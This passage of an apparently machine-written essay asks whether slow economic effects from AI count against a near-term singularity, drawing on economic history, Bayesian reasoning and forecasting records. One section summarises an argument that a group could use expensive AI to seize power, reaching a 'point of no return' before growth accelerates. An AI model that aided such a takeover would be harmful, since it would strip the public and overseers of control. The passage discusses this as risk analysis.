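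The argument requires AI to do physical as well as mental work. A chatbot can't repair a roof, and the robots that might do it need factories, materials and electricity. One reply is that growth could speed up well before AI does everything, as in Epoch AI's model. Another, suggested by Davidson and colleagues' work, is that higher output would pay for more factories and power stations. But money helps less when construction takes years, and shortages such as the current one in gas turbines could delay very fast growth considerably without preventing it.

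Governments could also slow AI's effects on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues accept that political and regulatory limits could substantially delay the use of AI even if the technical conditions were met. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, and concluded that together they do not decisively rule it out. A country that allowed AI to do most work might grow so much faster than its neighbours that they would feel pressure to follow. But hospitals and courts could keep requiring a human decision for reasons that have little to do with growth.

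Many AI researchers expect a long delay between AI being able to do all human work and AI doing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116, 69 years later. Both forecasts are probably out of date, since they were already 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the 2022 survey. Question wording can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, but that is too little to explain the gap. Explosive growth might come before full automation, though, if Epoch AI is right that automating 50–70% of tasks would be enough.

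## Does the microchip's delay count against a singularity?

Steam, electricity and the microchip were all slow to affect economic growth, and some people conclude from this that no singularity can be near. Their full argument has four premises.

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. Whatever delayed the earlier technologies will also delay AI.
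4. A singularity would have to pass through the economy first.

The microchip's delay is a good reason to doubt that economic growth will jump in the next few years. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a laboratory. The small effects economists have measured so far hardly strengthen or weaken either case.

### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known defence of slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think AI could matter as much as electricity did, but expect its main effects to take decades. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread as other powerful technologies have.

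Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps between a laboratory and the economy. Suppose researchers train a model that can read X-rays. A company then has to turn it into a product, radiologists have to learn to use it, and hospitals and courts have to decide who is responsible when it misses a tumour. A better model speeds up only the research. They therefore expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that people should not accept their view because a model disappoints, or reject it because of a breakthrough. Narayanan still expected the changes to take "decades, not months or years" when Mounk interviewed him in 2026 for *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

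They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically, which shows how quickly a company can remove some obstacles.

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, also expects the transition to take decades. He notes that railways at first increased the number of horses, because people still needed them to carry goods between the station and the farm. One reader objected that news of an invention now spreads in hours and that AI will itself speed up innovation. Crawford agreed that both could make this transition faster than earlier ones, but he still expected it to take decades. Another reader asked what would count as the end of the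 transition, and without an answer the forecast is hard to test. For example, the microprocessor took 24 years to raise American productivity growth, but firms are still finding uses for it after 55.

### Would AI face the same delays?

Earlier technologies do seem to have taken decades to raise national growth, although some factories near cheap hydroelectric power benefited within about ten years. AI may not face every cause of those delays. Most office workers already have a device that can run a chatbot, so they don't have to wait for new infrastructure as factories waited for power lines.

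Rules and habits could still cause long delays. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were no longer holding it up because earlier technologies had already improved them. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

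These points apply best to AI as a tool that people use. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) agrees that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology and that such technologies usually act gradually. But he argues that AI could also replace human labour in most fields. The closest comparisons would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

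Replacing workers with AI could avoid some of the delay. A firm that hires a new bookkeeper doesn't usually redesign its offices. If AI could do a bookkeeper's whole job, including asking questions and correcting its own mistakes, the firm could adopt it with little more trouble than hiring a person. New firms that relied almost entirely on AI could also take customers from older firms that were slow to change.

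Garfinkel's comparisons support expecting a larger change from AI than from computers, but not necessarily a faster one. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and the Industrial Revolution took several generations. People who expect AI to be quicker need another reason, such as the ease of copying software or the possibility that AI will speed up its own development.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would escape the delays, because better technical design can't remove obstacles in the outside world. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if anyone builds such an AI. An August 2026 essay listed in their *At a glance* offers early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that agents could still speed up research a good deal before they can do it alone.

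Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions now looks doubtful. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple software. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An analysis in July had found AI level with superforecasters, the forecasters with the best records. Neither result quite settles the matter, since one contest is a small sample and the prediction was mainly about teams. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about forecasting, they could still be right about the economy.

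### Could the decisive events come before the growth?

An economic singularity happens in the wider economy by definition, but an intelligence explosion does not have to. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* finds a basic disagreement on this point between Narayanan and Kapoor and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In *AI 2027*, researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers need to learn from how people use each generation of products, so slow adoption would slow the research too.

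Laboratories also need money, but not enough to show up in growth figures. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is about 0.3% of US output. AI companies could therefore pay for a great deal of research while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, is concerned with a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the dangers of AI. He argues that it could come years before growth accelerates, for several reasons:

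- **Cost.** An AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought is too expensive to replace an accountant, but a group trying to take over a government might gladly pay for it.
- **Time.** Raising world output means designing products and building factories, which could take longer than seizing power. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- **Secrecy.** Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, so that few businesses could use it.

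Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. The comparison is loose, partly because European diseases had killed so many people in the Americas, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it. He also accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it. He needs only the weaker claim that output is a poor guide to when that point will come, and his reasons support it well.

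A long delay could even make the eventual change more abrupt. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, which is very speculative, robots and other inventions take several years to reach enough workplaces to raise growth. Meanwhile, AI research accelerates and produces far more powerful technology. Annual growth in world output then goes from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between.

One objection is that there are many more ways to make money with AI than to cause a catastrophe with it, so economic growth should rise at least a little before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to do about 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks could already include enough to cause a catastrophe. The 30% is only an illustration, so his reply shows only that he could be right. He agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than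 economic output.

### Do small effects mean that AI is hype?

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same small effects, that AI's promoters have oversold it. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, a column from August 2026, calls AI "over-promising" and says it "has under-arrived". It cites a PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents. The column contrasts AI with electricity, which it says did better than people expected. But electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factory power 17 years after Edison's first power station opened, so electricity would also have looked disappointing at AI's age. The column allows that the promoters may be right in the long run.

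Enthusiasts often make the mistake David called "technological presbyopia." They can picture a technology's distant future but overlook the obstacles and dead ends on the way there. Mounk remembers someone in Silicon Valley pointing at a field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months. Nine years later they were not, though robots may build skyscrapers one day.

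David thought the charge of "hype" came from the same mistake. When the benefits don't arrive on time, disappointed people may dismiss the technology altogether, although only the timetable was wrong. He made this point about computers in 2000, and American productivity then grew even faster for several years.

But anyone can use this defence for a failed technology, by asking for another ten years. David himself didn't think success was guaranteed.

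### What an economist could have known in 1976

In 1976, five years after the 4004 went on sale, economists had some useful evidence about the microprocessor, but little of it came from national statistics.

| What she could have known | How much it helped |
|---|---|
| Output per hour was growing at less than half its earlier post-war rate | Hardly at all, because few firms used microprocessors and oil prices had just jumped |
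| Moore had predicted in 1975 that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years | A great deal, because the prediction held for decades |
| Manufacturers were putting microprocessors into calculators, games and control instruments | Quite a lot, because the same product was already useful in several industries |
| A few industries had bought many computers | A little, because few of those computers contained a microprocessor |

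She could reasonably have predicted that cheap computing would spread to most industries, but not that productivity growth would rise in 1995 or that the rise would last about ten years. The forecasters of 1978 and 1979, who had much the same evidence, predicted products far better than jobs. She also couldn't have drawn quite the same reassurance from the history of electric motors as people do now, because David didn't publish his comparison until 1990.

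### How far small effects should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much an observation should change our beliefs. For any two hypotheses, A and B,

new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the observation if A is true / chance if B is true)

The observation hardly changes the odds if it is about equally likely under both hypotheses. The probabilities below are invented. The last column starts again from the original probabilities and shows the result if effects are still small after 20 years.

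| Hypothesis | Original probability | Chance of small effects after 4 years | Probability after seeing them | Chance of small effects after 20 years | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads to an economic singularity | 20% | 85% | 18% | 10% | 3% |
| AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology | 60% | 95% | 61% | 60% | 62% |
| AI never has a large effect | 20% | 100% | 21% | 100% | 34% |

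Four years of small effects lower the probability of a singularity by only two percentage points and raise the probability that AI is mostly hype by one. Small effects after 20 years would be much stronger evidence against a singularity than small effects after four. They would be weaker evidence against AI being an ordinary general-purpose technology, since the microprocessor also had no visible effect on productivity growth after 20 years.

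The result depends on the kind of singularity. Someone who expected it to come very quickly might have thought there was only a 50% chance of seeing small effects after four years. Their probability of a singularity would then fall from 20% to 11%. Small effects so far are some evidence against the fastest scenarios, but very little against a singularity that starts in the 2030s.

### What recent forecasters got wrong

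Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared predictions with results in October 2026. Forecasters had underestimated AI's revenue, and its abilities even more. They were right to expect little effect on the wider economy.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% correct by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
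| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on national output and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects |

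Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 will probably prove too high. He chose which forecasts to compare and had argued since 2025 that very capable AI could arrive by 2030, but the gaps between forecasts and results in mathematics and programming are too large for his selection to explain.

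Forecasters in the late 1970s often expected new products too soon, but most forecasters in recent years have expected new AI abilities too late. Company leaders were the exception, since the abilities they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Technological presbyopia is therefore a better reason to doubt predictions about how soon AI will transform hospitals or factories than predictions about what it will be able to do.

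Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that this record fits their view, since abilities improved quickly while the economy changed little. But Todd had also expected most of the economy to carry on as usual for a while, although he thought far more dramatic changes might follow. Since both sides predicted this, we can't tell from it which of them is right.

### Observations that could settle the question

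An observation is more useful if it is likely on one view and unlikely on the other. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Either could happen well before national output changed. Automating research would be the stronger sign of a singularity, especially if progress then kept speeding up. Completing long software projects would be weaker evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor already expect AI to become very capable.

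How much people use AI at work is another early sign. Todd expects AI to assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, about twice the share at the end of 2025. Rapid growth in use would count against a long delay if firms also began to sell much more as a result, but use could also grow without raising sales, for example if people only wrote longer reports.

Economists mostly expect AI to improve faster than it changes the economy. Swedroe's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey of about 560 people that ended in February 2026. In it, 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, but the experts' median forecast for economic growth was only 2.5% a year. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that the experts thought that in the fastest scenarios growth could reach levels last seen around the Second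 World War.

Some of the people who disagree have bet on the outcome. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. If it does, Moll pays $80,000 to the other side, which includes the philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If it doesn't, Moll receives $20,000. The bet is fair if the chance of such a year is 20%:

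20% × $80,000 = 80% × $20,000 = $16,000

Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession won't count. The United States last grew that fast during the Second World War, because of military production rather than a new technology. In peacetime, a year like that would be very strong evidence that AI was not following the path of electricity or the microchip. A later singularity will still be possible if Moll wins, because in 2033 ChatGPT will be only as old as the microprocessor was in 1982. If he loses, and Kokotajlo is right about the order of events, the evidence may arrive too late to act on.
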